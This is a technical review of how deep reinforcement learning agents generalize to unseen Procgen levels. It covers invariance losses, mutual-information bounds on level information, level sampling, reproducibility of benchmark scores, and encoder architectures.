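When the adversarial loss has a weight of 0.001, moving the discriminator's output from 0.9 to 0.5 improves the objective by 0.0005. The entropy bonus, weighted at 0.01, gives the same improvement when the policy's entropy rises by 0.05, and the maximum entropy for 15 actions is 2.7. The adversarial loss can still affect features that the policy doesn't need, because nothing else in the objective preserves them. The small weight may be why the loss did no visible harm in BigFish and Miner, where the agent has to know its progress.

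For control tasks with distracting videos in the background, the same search gave a weight of 0.1, 100 times as large. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, swinging it up, and catching a ball in a cup. Each episode used a background from a fixed list, and the test backgrounds were new. Both DAAC and IDAAC did better than PPO, PPG and UCB-DrAC.

Episodes in these tasks all last the same number of steps, so differences in length can't explain why a large weight worked there. A more likely reason is that an encoder that memorizes a training video also captures how far the video has played. Hiding the order of frames would then discourage memorization.

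Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that invariance to the remaining steps won't help with every problem. They expect the largest gains where the agent sees only part of the level, has to reach a goal, and faces episodes of different lengths, as when navigating different layouts. Climber and CaveFlyer fit this description and improved in both studies. Neither study found an improvement on Ninja or Jumper, which Raileanu and Fergus also use to illustrate the problem.

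Plunder, which had the largest gain, fits poorly because the agent has no goal to reach and just sinks enemy ships until an on-screen timer runs out. The timer makes frames easy to order but reveals little about the level, so the loss may help by making the policy's actions depend less on the timer. Nobody appears to have tested this, for example by retraining DAAC with the timer covered.

Some later researchers have left out the order loss. Yuan and colleagues built their method on DAAC, although they had also run IDAAC. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes another adversarial method and compares it with PPO and DAAC on eight games in hard mode, with 500 training levels and 50 million steps.

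## How much the features reveal about the level, and what that predicts

Adversarial losses and separate networks are both meant to reduce the information a policy can use to identify a level. Researchers measure this information as level information, the mutual information between an agent's features and the identity of the training level. A theorem connects a similar, but not identical, quantity to the generalization gap.

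### Mutual information and the bound

For features $Z$ and level $L$, the mutual information is

$$I(Z;L)=\sum_{z,\ell}p(z,\ell)\ln\frac{p(z,\ell)}{p(z)\,p(\ell)}=H(L)-H(L\mid Z)$$

$H(L)$ is the uncertainty about the level before seeing the features, and $H(L\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. For 200 equally likely levels, $H(L)=\ln 200\approx 5.3$ nats. Features that always narrow the level down to 20 candidates leave $\ln 20\approx 3.0$ nats of uncertainty, so they contain 2.3 nats of information about the level.

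Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, showed for supervised learning that an algorithm can't overfit much if its output depends little on its particular training data. Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, extended the result to game levels. In *DRED*, Garcin and colleagues write it as

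$$\text{gap}\le\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I}$$

where $|L|$ is the number of training levels and every expected return lies between $-D/2$ and $D/2$.

The proof treats each level as one sample, as supervised learning treats a labeled image. A level is a fixed rule that turns any sequence of actions into observations and rewards, and the generator draws levels independently. For a policy chosen before the levels are drawn, the average return on them is an unbiased estimate of the return on all levels. Because returns are bounded, this average rarely strays much further than $\sigma=D/\sqrt{|L|}$ from the true value. But training chooses the policy using those same levels, so it can favor one that happens to suit them. Xu and Raginsky's theorem limits the expected gap between the policy's return on the training levels and its return on all levels to $\sqrt{2\sigma^2 I}$, where $I$ measures how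 strongly the policy depends on the training levels.

Suppose all returns lie between $-10$ and $10$, so $D=20$. If an agent trained on 200 levels can identify the level every time, $I=\ln 200$ and the formula gives a gap of at most 4.6. If $I$ is only 2.5 nats, the limit is 3.2. With 10,000 levels, $I$ can't exceed $\ln 10{,}000\approx 9.2$, so the gap is at most 0.86.

### Why the formula is only a guide

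In these figures, $I$ measures how much one frame's features reveal about the current level. The lemma by Bertran and colleagues instead uses the mutual information between the entire randomly drawn set of levels and the trained policy, which can be far larger.

For example, an agent could memorize a winning routine for each of 10,000 levels and stand still in all others. It would score 10 in training and 0 on new levels, although the per-frame formula allows a gap of only 0.86. The lemma still holds, because this policy contains a lot of information about its training set. If a generator can make a million levels, identifying which 200 an agent has memorized takes about 1,900 nats. The lemma then limits the gap to 87, which doesn't help because the gap can't exceed 10 anyway. To get a limit below 10 with 200 levels, the policy would have to retain less than 25 nats about the whole set, or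 an eighth of a nat per level.

The per-frame version also fails for real agents. In Heist, the PPO agents that Garcin and colleagues trained scored 8.0 on training levels and 2.9 on unseen ones. That gap of 5.1 exceeds the 4.6 that the formula allows even for perfect identification. Heist returns lie between 0 and 10, so we can also subtract 5 from each and use $D=10$, which lowers the limit to 2.3. The gap of 4.0 in Maze also exceeds this lower limit.

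According to *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), an algorithm that ignores its data has zero information and zero expected gap. The theorem gives no finite limit on the gap for a deterministic algorithm with continuous data and outputs, because the information is infinite. Bertran and colleagues also state their lemma for the expected absolute gap. *A unified framework for information-theoretic generalization bounds* (2023) shows that this version needs an extra term, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{|L|}$. A policy chosen in advance that wins half of all levels would typically score about 0.3 above or below its true average on a set of 200 by chance.

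Measuring the lemma's information directly would require training many agents on many different sets of levels. *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (2021) tightens the theorem by using information about small subsets of the training data, down to a single example, but estimating that also requires comparing agents trained on different data. Researchers therefore measure per-frame level information, which takes little compute, but whether it predicts the gap has to be tested empirically.

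### Why recognizing levels pays during training

Bertran and colleagues prove that the policy that does best on new levels can do worse on the training levels than a policy that recognizes them. In their example, an agent chooses among buttons that pay out at random. Suppose there are five buttons, one paying 60% of the time and the others 50%. The best policy for new levels always presses the 60% button and wins 60% of the time. But a training level fixes in advance which buttons pay at each step, so an agent that replays the level can memorize them. At least one button pays in 97.5% of steps, so this agent wins almost every time. On a new level, the same choices win between 50% and 60% of the time.

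They compare this to speedrunning, in which a player who has memorized a level takes jumps that would be reckless for anyone else. To look for this behavior in CoinRun, they trained agents with memory for 256 million frames. The baseline agent, which trained on 500 levels, scored 9.74 on them and 7.47 on unseen ones. An agent that trained on unlimited levels scored 9.14 on those 500 and 9.05 on unseen levels. On the 500 levels, it took 4.65 steps longer than the baseline to reach the coin, in episodes that last about 50 steps. On unseen levels, the difference was 1.5 steps. Both differences vary widely from level to level, but the pattern is consistent with the baseline having memorized where the hazards are in its training levels.

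Their remedy gives each of ten policies its own share of the training levels and collects data with the average of all ten, so a trick learned in one level has little influence on behavior. This raised the score on unseen levels to 8.23.

### Two ways to estimate level information

In *DRED*, the estimate comes from a linear classifier that predicts the level from the last layer shared by the policy and the critic. Such a classifier is often called a probe. Garcin and colleagues fit it on one set of recorded frames and test it on another. With $p_\theta(\ell\mid z)$ for the probability that it gives the correct level, the estimate is

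$$I(Z;L)\approx\ln 200+\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p_\theta(\ell_n\mid z_n)$$

The second term gets closer to zero as the probe assigns more probability to the correct level. For PPO, the average over the 16 Procgen games was 3.31 nats. The probe's overall accuracy was 49%, but accuracy ranged from 12% in Leaper to 92% in Miner.

The probe can miss information that a nonlinear network could use, so on average it underestimates how much level information the features contain. The features may also contain level information that the policy ignores. Information can only be lost between the features and the action probabilities, so the amount in the features is an upper limit on how much the agent's behavior depends on the level. Because the probe tends to underestimate this limit, its estimate could be higher or lower than the amount of level information in the policy.

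The probe's accuracy and the estimated information can also move in opposite directions. In Heist, one way of choosing training levels cut accuracy from 78% to 38%, yet the estimated information rose from 3.68 to 4.08 nats. This is probably because the formula for estimating information heavily penalizes confident mistakes, while accuracy counts all mistakes equally.

Garcin and colleagues (2025) used distances between features instead. They took 4,096 frames from each trained agent, or about 20 per level. For each frame, the method finds the distance to the third-nearest neighbor from the same level and counts the frames from all levels within that distance. If the features form a tight cluster for each level, the count is 3 and the frame contributes about $\ln(4096/20)\approx 5.3$ nats. If the levels are thoroughly mixed, the count is about 600 and the contribution is close to zero. The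 method can detect nonlinear patterns, but its estimates are sometimes too low for raw images.

### Choosing levels the agent can't recognize

If level information causes overfitting, training on levels that the agent can't easily identify should help. Garcin and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the next training level. Uniform sampling picks all 200 levels equally often. Value-loss sampling, from prioritized level replay, favors levels where the critic's predictions are inaccurate. Information-minimizing sampling favors levels that the probe identifies less accurately. The last two methods also replay levels that the agent hasn't visited for a while.

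Garcin and colleagues argued in 2023 that value-loss sampling should reduce level information, although it wasn't designed to. As with the two Ninja openings, a critic can predict exact values only by recognizing the level, so a very low value loss suggests that the agent has memorized it. Under value-loss sampling, the agent plays that level less often, which limits further memorization.

The table gives averages over the 16 games and five training runs. Both score columns are percentages of uniform sampling's score on unseen levels, so the gap is the difference between them.

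| Sampling | Level information (nats) | Probe accuracy | Training levels | Unseen levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3.31 | 49% | 153 | 100 | 53 |
| Value loss | 2.61 | 35% | 170 | 130 | 40 |
| Information-minimizing | 2.00 | 19% | 113 | 97 | 16 |

Across all games and sampling methods, level information correlated with the gap at 0.6, so it accounts for about a third of the variation in the gap. With rescaled gaps, the correlation was 0.5. Comparisons within games support the link. Value-loss sampling reduced level information in 11 games, and the gap shrank in 10 of them. In the other five games, level information rose and the gap changed by 0.4 points or less.

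Yet the method that most directly targeted level information had the lowest score on unseen levels. Its score of 97 was not clearly worse than the 100 for uniform sampling, but it was far below the 130 for value-loss sampling. Mixing the two adaptive methods gave 131, which was not significantly better than value-loss sampling alone.

### Why a bound on the gap doesn't bound the test return

Shrinking the gap raises the return on unseen levels only if the training return falls by less than the gap does. Information-minimizing sampling shrank the gap by 37 points but lowered the training score by 40.

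A smaller gap between training and unseen levels can accompany lower scores on both. In BigFish, agents trained with value-loss sampling scored 13.6 on training levels and 11.5 on unseen ones, a gap of 2.1 points. Information-minimizing sampling cut the gap to 0.9, but the scores were only 8.2 and 7.3. In Dodgeball, the gap almost vanished because the agent had learned so little, scoring 1.0 and 0.9. An agent can also gain level information simply by playing better. In Leaper, value-loss sampling raised level information from 1.06 to 1.72 nats, and scores rose from about 4.5 to about 7.1 on both training and unseen levels.

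On FruitBot, value-loss sampling reduced the probe's accuracy from 18% to 3%, and the score on unseen levels was 28.4, compared with 27.7 for uniform sampling. Removing nearly all the level information that a linear probe could find did no harm there. The poor overall result may therefore come less from the loss of level information than from how the method removed it.

Unequal sampling also changes what the agent practices. In Miner, value-loss agents did about as well on their own mix of levels as uniformly trained agents did on theirs, but worse when all training levels were weighted equally. Adding training levels reduced their generalization gap by lowering the training score, without raising the test score. The gap doesn't capture this problem, so Garcin and colleagues measure it separately as the return on the sampled mix minus the return on all training levels weighted equally.

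A more severe version appeared in Minigrid, a simple navigation task with 512 training levels. One method trained the agent on levels made by repeated random edits, which changed how the terrain related to the goal. The agent averaged 0.27 on the 512 levels and 0.29 on unseen ones, so it had no generalization gap but played badly. Sampling the 512 levels uniformly gave 0.93 and 0.67. DRED, which generates extra levels with a model trained on the original 512, reached 0.92 and 0.82. It both increases the number of levels in the formula and makes each one harder to recognize.

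### Level information in separate actors and critics

Garcin and colleagues (2025) measured how much level information a PPO agent's features held when the actor and critic had separate networks. Compared with the features of a shared network, the actor's had 20% less and the critic's had 35% more, which fits the argument for decoupling.

The actor with the least level information doesn't necessarily play best. The table shows how much of the level information in the game's images each actor's features retained. All agents except the first have separate networks.

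| Agent | Level information retained | Effect on returns |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, shared network | 65% | Baseline |
| PPO | 52% | Better than shared PPO |
| PPO with data augmentation | 54% | Better than PPO |
| PPO with MICo on the actor | 85% | Generally worse than PPO |
| PPG | 76% | Better than PPO |
| PPG with an advantage output | 63% | Much the same as PPG |
| DCPG | 76% | Better than PPO |

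PPG and DCPG retain far more level information than decoupled PPO and still perform better, and removing a sixth of PPG's level information brought no noticeable benefit. MICo is the only clear case in this table where more level information coincides with worse performance. Measuring level information can help explain why a particular change hurt or helped, but it is a poor way to rank different algorithms.

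### The level information a good policy needs

Some level information can't be removed without making the policy worse. Garcin and colleagues prove that features must contain level information if the images contain it and some feature value is more common in one level than across all levels. This applies even to an ideal actor that retains only the best action.

On their assembly line, that actor needs one feature, which indicates whether the current part is defective. If 10% of parts are defective in one level and 30% in another, seeing a defective part makes the second level three times as likely as the first. Averaged over all parts, the feature contains about 0.03 nats of information about the level, out of a maximum of 0.69 for two levels.

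The lemma shows that this minimum is above zero, but not how large it is in Procgen. It is at most $\ln 15\approx 2.7$ nats, because a feature that encodes only which of the 15 actions to take can't contain more information than that. PPO's features averaged 3.3 nats about the level by the linear probe and reached 4.8 in Miner, so at least some of that information isn't needed to choose the best action in a frame. The true minimum is probably much lower than 2.7 nats, because most levels of a game require a similar mix of actions.

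### Invariances that agents learn unprompted

Training can also produce invariances that no penalty targets. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compared PPO with the deep Q-network (DQN), which learns the value of each action and has no separate policy. Both used the same network design up to the output layers, and both learned to reach a goal in a maze that requires six left-or-right choices.

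The researchers then measured how similar the features were between states with the same best action, and between states that are equivalent under a symmetry of the maze. Such a symmetry relabels the states and actions while leaving all transitions and rewards unchanged. PPO's features were similar for states with the same best action, while DQN's were similar for symmetric states. Only 5% of the pairs with the same best action are also symmetric.

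The difference between DQN's and PPO's features seems to depend more on the learning objective than on how the agent collects data. DQN learns from stored past experience and PPO from fresh data, so Halvagal and colleagues trained SARSA, which learns values like DQN but uses fresh data like PPO, in a smaller maze. Its features resembled DQN's. The same contrast between DQN and PPO appeared in a pole-balancing task and in Pong, although DQN's grouping was weaker there.

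PPO's features in the maze are close to those of the ideal actor on the assembly line, even though the policy and the critic shared an encoder. Each of these agents trained in a single environment and had no level to identify, so this result is compatible with Procgen, where shared PPO features reveal so much about the level. Features that are similar for states with the same best action could also still contain a smaller component that would distinguish levels.

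Grouping states by action did not help when the agents moved to a different game. Halvagal and colleagues pretrained agents on one of three Atari games and then trained them on another, with three runs each. DQN generally benefited from the pretraining, while PPO mostly gained nothing or did worse. The researchers had predicted this because the games use different actions, so features organized around the best action have to be relearned. In Procgen, actions keep their meaning from one level to the next, which removes that disadvantage.

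## Comparisons on the Procgen games

Researchers mostly judge invariance methods by their returns on unseen Procgen levels. Many still compare against the results that Raileanu and Fergus published in 2021, when IDAAC had the best scores on the benchmark. Later methods have higher scores, but the 2021 results show clearly which games an invariance method helps with.

### The 2021 scores

Every agent trained in easy mode on 200 levels for 25 million steps, with ten runs per game. The table gives average returns on unseen levels. UCB-DrAC trains the policy and the value function to give the same outputs for an image and an altered copy of it.

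| Game | PPO | UCB-DrAC | PPG | DAAC | IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 3.7 | 9.2 | 11.2 | 17.8 | 18.5 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 30.0 | 47.2 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| FruitBot | 26.2 | 27.6 | 27.8 | 28.6 | 27.9 |
| BossFight | 7.4 | 7.8 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 9.8 |
| Ninja | 5.9 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Plunder | 5.2 | 8.3 | 14.3 | 20.7 | 23.3 |
| CaveFlyer | 5.1 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| CoinRun | 8.6 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 9.2 | 9.4 |
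| Jumper | 5.9 | 6.2 | 5.9 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| Chaser | 3.5 | 6.3 | 9.8 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Climber | 5.6 | 6.3 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 8.3 |
| Dodgeball | 1.6 | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Heist | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Leaper | 4.9 | 4.8 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| Maze | 5.5 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Miner | 8.4 | 9.2 | 7.4 | 8.6 | 9.5 |

IDAAC has a higher average return than PPO in every game except CaveFlyer. Its return is five times PPO's in BigFish and four and a half times PPO's in Plunder, but in half of the games it scores less than a third more than PPO.

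PPG has the highest returns in StarPilot, BossFight, CaveFlyer, Chaser and Leaper. Its lead over IDAAC is far larger than the variation between runs in StarPilot, CaveFlyer and Chaser, and around two standard errors in BossFight and Leaper. PPG trains the policy's features to predict the value, which DAAC was designed to avoid, so these results are evidence against a general rule that value gradients harm the policy.

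Climber is the best example of IDAAC generalizing better than PPG. Both averaged 10.2 on its training levels, but on unseen levels PPG averaged 2.8 and IDAAC 8.3.

### Better generalization or better play

A method can raise the test return by playing better everywhere or by losing less on new levels. IDAAC's gain over PPO splits exactly into these two parts:

$$\Delta \bar R_{\text{test}}=\Delta \bar R_{\text{train}}+\left(\text{gap}_{\text{PPO}}-\text{gap}_{\text{IDAAC}}\right)$$

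In BigFish, 12.6 of the 14.8 gain came from a higher training return and 2.2 from a smaller generalization gap. In Plunder, the training return rose from 6.1 to 24.6 and the gap grew slightly, from 0.9 to 1.3. PPO had hardly overfitted in Plunder, but it scored poorly on both training and unseen levels.

The table averages over the 16 games, using returns rescaled with the benchmark's constants.

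| Method | Training levels | Unseen levels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| PPG | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| IDAAC | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

On this scale, IDAAC has a smaller average gap than PPO, but more than three quarters of the reduction comes from Maze and Heist, where its training returns fell sharply. In the other 14 games, IDAAC scores higher than PPO by an average of 0.21 on unseen levels and 0.19 on training levels, so most of its advantage there comes from playing better on both.

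Invariance may still play a role, since features that work on many levels could also speed up training. But a better training schedule would produce the same pattern, and DAAC's schedule differs a lot from PPO's. PPG also generalizes worse than PPO by this measure, yet scores higher on unseen levels because it plays much better in training. The 2021 paper describes DAAC and IDAAC as ahead of all the baselines in training, but PPG has the highest total in its results, with 144.5 against IDAAC's 132.2.

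### One number for 16 games

IDAAC's published PPO-normalized score is 163.7%, but other ways of averaging give a much smaller advantage over PPO. In the table, every column after the first comes from the game averages above.

| Method | Published total | Mean | Mean without BigFish and Plunder | Median | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB-DrAC | 139.7 | 136 | 126 | 112 | 115 |
| PPG | 152.2 | 150 | 131 | 125 | 128 |
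| DAAC | 162.3 | 169 | 130 | 131 | 129 |
| IDAAC | 163.7 | 176 | 134 | 136 | 133 |

BigFish and Plunder account for a large part of IDAAC's mean of 176%. Without those two games, the mean falls to 134% and IDAAC's lead over PPG shrinks from 26 points to 3. Leaving out a method's two best games puts it at a disadvantage, but the median across all 16 games is just as low. In a typical game, IDAAC scores about a third more than PPO.

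When returns are rescaled by the benchmark's constants instead of PPO's scores, IDAAC leads PPG more clearly than in the table without BigFish and Plunder. The mean scores are 0.50 for IDAAC, 0.48 for DAAC, 0.45 for PPG and 0.39 for UCB-DrAC.

The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Researchers normally apply it to individual runs. Ten runs on each of 16 games give 160 rescaled scores, and the IQM averages the middle 80. One game with a very large gain can't dominate the result, and the IQM uses more of the data than the median does.

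The interquartile mean (IQM) can hide failures. IDAAC's four lowest rescaled scores are in Heist, Dodgeball, Maze and CaveFlyer. An IQM of its 16 game averages excludes these four games and the four best, and comes to 0.56, higher than the ordinary mean.

A bootstrap interval shows how much a total might change if the researchers trained the agents again. For each game, a program draws ten scores at random from the ten runs, with replacement, so some runs can appear more than once and others not at all. It recomputes the total, repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Later papers cite *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) for these methods. The interval accounts for random variation between training runs, but not for the choice of games or for more careful tuning of one method.

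Differences in tuning could have affected the 2021 comparison. Raileanu and Fergus searched over five settings for their own methods and used the recommended settings for the others. The recommendations for PPG, UCB-DrAC and two other baselines came from extensive searches on Procgen, but those for two more came from CoinRun alone. One of these two, IBAC-SNI, is related to the invariance methods because it restricts how much information the features contain about the image. It scored 102.9%, barely better than PPO, and might have done better with settings chosen for all the games.

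### Attempts to reproduce the scores

Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, ran the original code for IDAAC and for LEEP, which trains several policies on different samples of levels. They used the recommended settings and contacted the researchers behind both methods, but still couldn't reproduce the published results in some games. For those games they reported the published scores instead, and they note that this gave IDAAC and LEEP an advantage.

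The paper doesn't name the games where its own IDAAC runs fell short. The table doesn't identify them or show the size of the shortfalls either, because its IDAAC averages match the 2021 averages in all 16 games. Papers that copy the table's IDAAC column don't independently confirm the 2021 results.

Yuan and colleagues had more success with the same released code. Their IDAAC averages were within 0.5 of the published ones in all eight games compared in the section on the order of frames. One of these games is Plunder, so at least one of the two largest gains is reproducible.

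The PPO baseline also varies between papers. Zisselman and colleagues report PPO averages that differ from Raileanu and Fergus's in 11 games. Their PPO agent scored 2.9 in BigFish instead of 3.7, which raises IDAAC's normalized score in that game from 500% to 638%, although IDAAC's own return is the same. In Plunder, their agent scored 7.8 instead of 5.2, which lowers IDAAC's normalized score from 448% to 299%. These two changes nearly cancel, and IDAAC's mean over all the games is 174% with the new baseline.

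PPG's total also varies between papers, with 152.2% here and 160.3% in the experiments by Moon and colleagues. A difference of a few points between methods from separate papers therefore means little.

LEEP did much worse on the full suite than its original results on four games suggest. In the table by Zisselman and colleagues, its mean score was about 80% of PPO's, and it beat PPO only in BigFish, Maze and Heist. In Miner it scored 1.1, against 7.8 for PPO. They also trained LEEP for 50 million steps and found a similar pattern when they compared it with their own method, which adds exploration at test time.

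Some published training scores for prioritized level replay (PLR) are also puzzling. According to the 2021 paper, PLR averaged 2.6 on StarPilot's training levels and 27.9 on unseen ones. PLR chooses which levels to practice, so the training score may come from a selection of difficult levels. Even so, its training scores for individual games average 71% of PPO's, while the same paper gives a total of 106.7%. Zisselman and colleagues reprint the scores for individual games.

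### Two agents with opposing encoders

Several papers from 2025 pursue the same goal as IDAAC without an environment label or a discriminator. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* trains two PPO agents that interfere with each other's features. Each agent has an encoder $\psi$ and a policy $\pi$. Agent 1 passes a frame $s$ from its own games through both encoders and adds two terms to its loss:

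$$L=L_{\text{PPO}}+\alpha\left(D_{\text{own}}-D_{\text{other}}\right)$$

$$D_{\text{own}}=\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_1(\cdot\mid\psi_1(s)),\,\pi_1(\cdot\mid\psi_2(s))\right],\qquad D_{\text{other}}=\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_2(\cdot\mid\psi_2(s)),\,\pi_2(\cdot\mid\psi_1(s))\right]$$

Here $L_{\text{PPO}}$ is PPO's loss, and $\alpha$ is 1. Minimizing the first term trains agent 1 to act the same way on either encoder's features. Maximizing the second pushes both encoders toward features that change agent 2's actions, while agent 2's policy stays fixed. Agent 2 does the same with the roles swapped. The encoders are meant to differ in irrelevant details, so that each policy learns to ignore those details.

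The loss compares two encoders' representations of the same frame, not frames from different levels, so a background that both encoders represent in the same way can stay in the features without penalty. The paper acknowledges that it can't directly measure whether a policy acts alike in equivalent situations from different levels, because the agent is never told which situations are equivalent.

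The table gives returns on unseen levels in the eight hard-mode games, averaged over three seeds and the whole of training.

| Game | PPO | DAAC | Adversarial PPO, agent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 0.49 | 1.19 | 7.90 |
| BossFight | 6.20 | 4.66 | 7.96 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.16 | 1.85 | 2.77 |
| Chaser | 2.63 | 1.96 | 4.22 |
| Climber | 3.23 | 3.30 | 4.47 |
| CoinRun | 4.59 | 6.74 | 6.71 |
| Dodgeball | 1.59 | 1.38 | 1.55 |
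| FruitBot | 1.04 | −0.86 | 8.03 |
| Average | 2.87 | 2.53 | 5.45 |

The second agent averaged 5.51. DAAC beat PPO in only three of the eight games, which is surprising after its easy-mode results. This is weak evidence against decoupling, because DAAC ran with the settings chosen for easy mode, and averaging over all of training penalizes a method that starts slowly, even if it finishes well. The early, unskilled phase lowers these averages so much that PPO's 4.59 in CoinRun is below the benchmark's minimum score of 5.

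BigFish and FruitBot account for 70% of the adversarial method's gain over PPO. PPO hardly learned either game in this experiment, so the gain may come as much from learning the games at all as from ignoring irrelevant features. The adversarial method also collects data with two agents, and the comparison includes no PPO agent with twice the data and twice the network size.

### Two agents that imitate each other

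*Representation Convergence* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) includes that missing control, for a method that does nearly the reverse. The method, called mutual distillation, trains two PPO agents that play separately. Each agent minimizes the divergence between the other agent's action probabilities and its own on the frames it has collected.

Their explanation uses a game in which the agent picks up a coin. In one agent's data, the coin is always on the right when the background is red and on the left when it is cyan. In the other agent's data, the coin can be on either side, whatever the background. An agent that follows the background will disagree with one that looks for the coin, so the pressure to agree favors looking for the coin.

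In the experiments, both agents train on the same 500 levels, so both can learn the same misleading correlation from those levels. Their data differ only because they start with different random weights and take different actions. Mutual distillation can discourage a shortcut that only one agent discovers, but it is less effective when both discover the same one.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on all 16 games in hard mode for 50 million steps, with three seeds. Their learning curves show higher returns than PPO on unseen levels across the suite, with especially large gains in BigFish, Dodgeball and FruitBot. They don't claim state-of-the-art results or compare the method with DAAC or IDAAC. In the ablation games, doubling PPO's network, batch size and number of steps didn't produce as large a gain, so the extra resources alone don't explain the method's improvement.

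Xie and colleagues also measured how much the policy changes when a random convolutional layer distorts the image. The average divergence in BossFight fell from 8.19 for PPO to 0.32, and it also fell in the other six games tested. But this measure favors policies that spread their probability over many actions. A policy that ignored the screen completely would have zero divergence, and they use such a policy as a counterexample in their theory. Their test of the encoder is more convincing. They froze each method's encoder and trained a new policy on top, and the policies using the distilled encoder generalized better in the four games shown.

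Their theorem relating robustness to generalization assumes that all levels share the same underlying game and differ only in appearance. This assumption fits a change of background but not a new arrangement of platforms, so the theorem covers only part of what varies in Procgen. The dual-agent paper has the same first author and a similar PPO setup, so the two sets of results aren't fully independent.

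### Matching an image with its altered copy

Nafi and Hsu (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to Augmentation-based Self-Supervised Representation Learning for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, introduced RAIR, which penalizes the encoder directly. It alters a frame $s$, for example by cropping it or changing its colors, and makes the features of the two versions point in the same direction:

$$L_{\text{RAIR}}=1-\cos\left(f(s),\,f(t(s))\right)$$

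Here $f$ is the encoder and $t$ is the alteration. The altered copy serves only as a target, so no gradient passes through it. Training first reduces this loss and then applies the PPO update.

Unlike a domain classifier, RAIR compares each frame only with an altered copy of itself, so it doesn't push the encoder to represent a frame where the agent should jump the same way as one where it shouldn't. But it can only train the encoder to ignore changes that the researcher knows how to make, and cropping a frame can't turn one Ninja level into another with a different layout.

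The experiments use 200 training levels, all 16 games and five seeds. The table gives PPO-normalized returns on unseen levels. DrAC is UCB-DrAC with a fixed alteration. CURL and SODA also train the encoder on altered images.

| Alteration | DrAC | CURL | SODA | RAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | 136.0 | 125.1 | 131.8 | 134.0 |
| Color jitter | 119.3 | 138.3 | 129.8 | 140.4 |
| Grayscale | 95.0 | 141.1 | 136.8 | 130.9 |
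| Cutout | 109.2 | 119.0 | 113.2 | 127.4 |

RAIR scores highest with two of the four alterations. Its clearest advantage is consistency, since its scores span 13 points, while DrAC's span 41. Nafi and Hsu didn't test DAAC or IDAAC. RAIR's best total is below IDAAC's published 163.7%, but the PPO baselines differ, and their short paper doesn't give the number of training steps.

### Gains from the encoder's architecture

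An encoder can also have some invariance built in, without an extra loss term. Most of the Procgen agents discussed here use the Impala encoder, whose last convolutional layer produces a stack of small grids. Impala flattens these grids into one list of numbers, which preserves where on the screen each feature appeared. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein et al., 2025) replaces each grid with its average.

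In an encoder of twice the usual width, this reduces the list from 4,096 numbers to 64. The whole network shrinks from 1.44 million parameters to 0.41 million, because most of Impala's parameters are in the layer that takes the list as input. In the easy-mode protocol with five seeds, the largest Impoola network had 35% fewer parameters than the largest Impala network and a 17% higher IQM on unseen levels.

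Impoola's improvement over Impala on Procgen is mostly in generalization. In easy mode, it was only slightly ahead on the training levels but clearly ahead on unseen ones. In hard mode, with 1,000 training levels and 100 million steps, it was ahead on both. It also did better when agents trained on unlimited levels, so less overfitting can't be its only benefit.

Trumpp and colleagues attribute the gain to lower sensitivity to position. They shifted all the fish in BigFish frames together by up to eight pixels and found that the action probabilities changed much less with Impoola. The largest gains came in games where the view doesn't follow the agent, so the same situation can occur anywhere on the screen. In CoinRun and Ninja, where it does, Impala did better in easy mode, especially early in training.

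One variant is evidence against the rival explanation that the results came from the smaller network. It shrank each grid to one number with a learned filter instead of an average, which left the next layer equally small, but it remained sensitive to position and performed substantially worse.

*Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) also changes the network, so that the policy learns to ignore unnecessary relations between state variables. It reports significantly better generalization on Procgen tasks with 200 training levels. Combining Impoola with IDAAC's losses would show whether the benefits of the two kinds of invariance are additive, but nobody appears to have tried it.

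### Which scores are comparable

Papers that use the same 16 games may still be measuring different things.

| Source | Mode | Training levels | Steps | Runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raileanu and Fergus | Easy | 200 | 25 million | 10 | Final return, unseen levels |
| Zisselman and colleagues | Easy | 200 | 25 million | 10 | Final return, unseen levels |
| Trumpp and colleagues | Easy | 200 | 25 million | 5 | Rescaled IQM, unseen levels |
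| Trumpp and colleagues | Hard | 1,000 | 100 million | 5 | Rescaled IQM, unseen levels |
| Nafi and Hsu | Not given | 200 | Not given | 5 | Percentage of PPO, unseen levels |
| Xie and colleagues | Hard | 500 | 50 million | 3 | Learning curves, unseen levels |

The first three rows are the closest match, but even there, Trumpp and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.999, so only the comparison between their own two encoders isolates the effect of averaging. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* also trains on 200 easy levels but excludes them from the test. Raileanu and Fergus test on all seeds, but this makes almost no difference because a random seed is very unlikely to be one of the 200.

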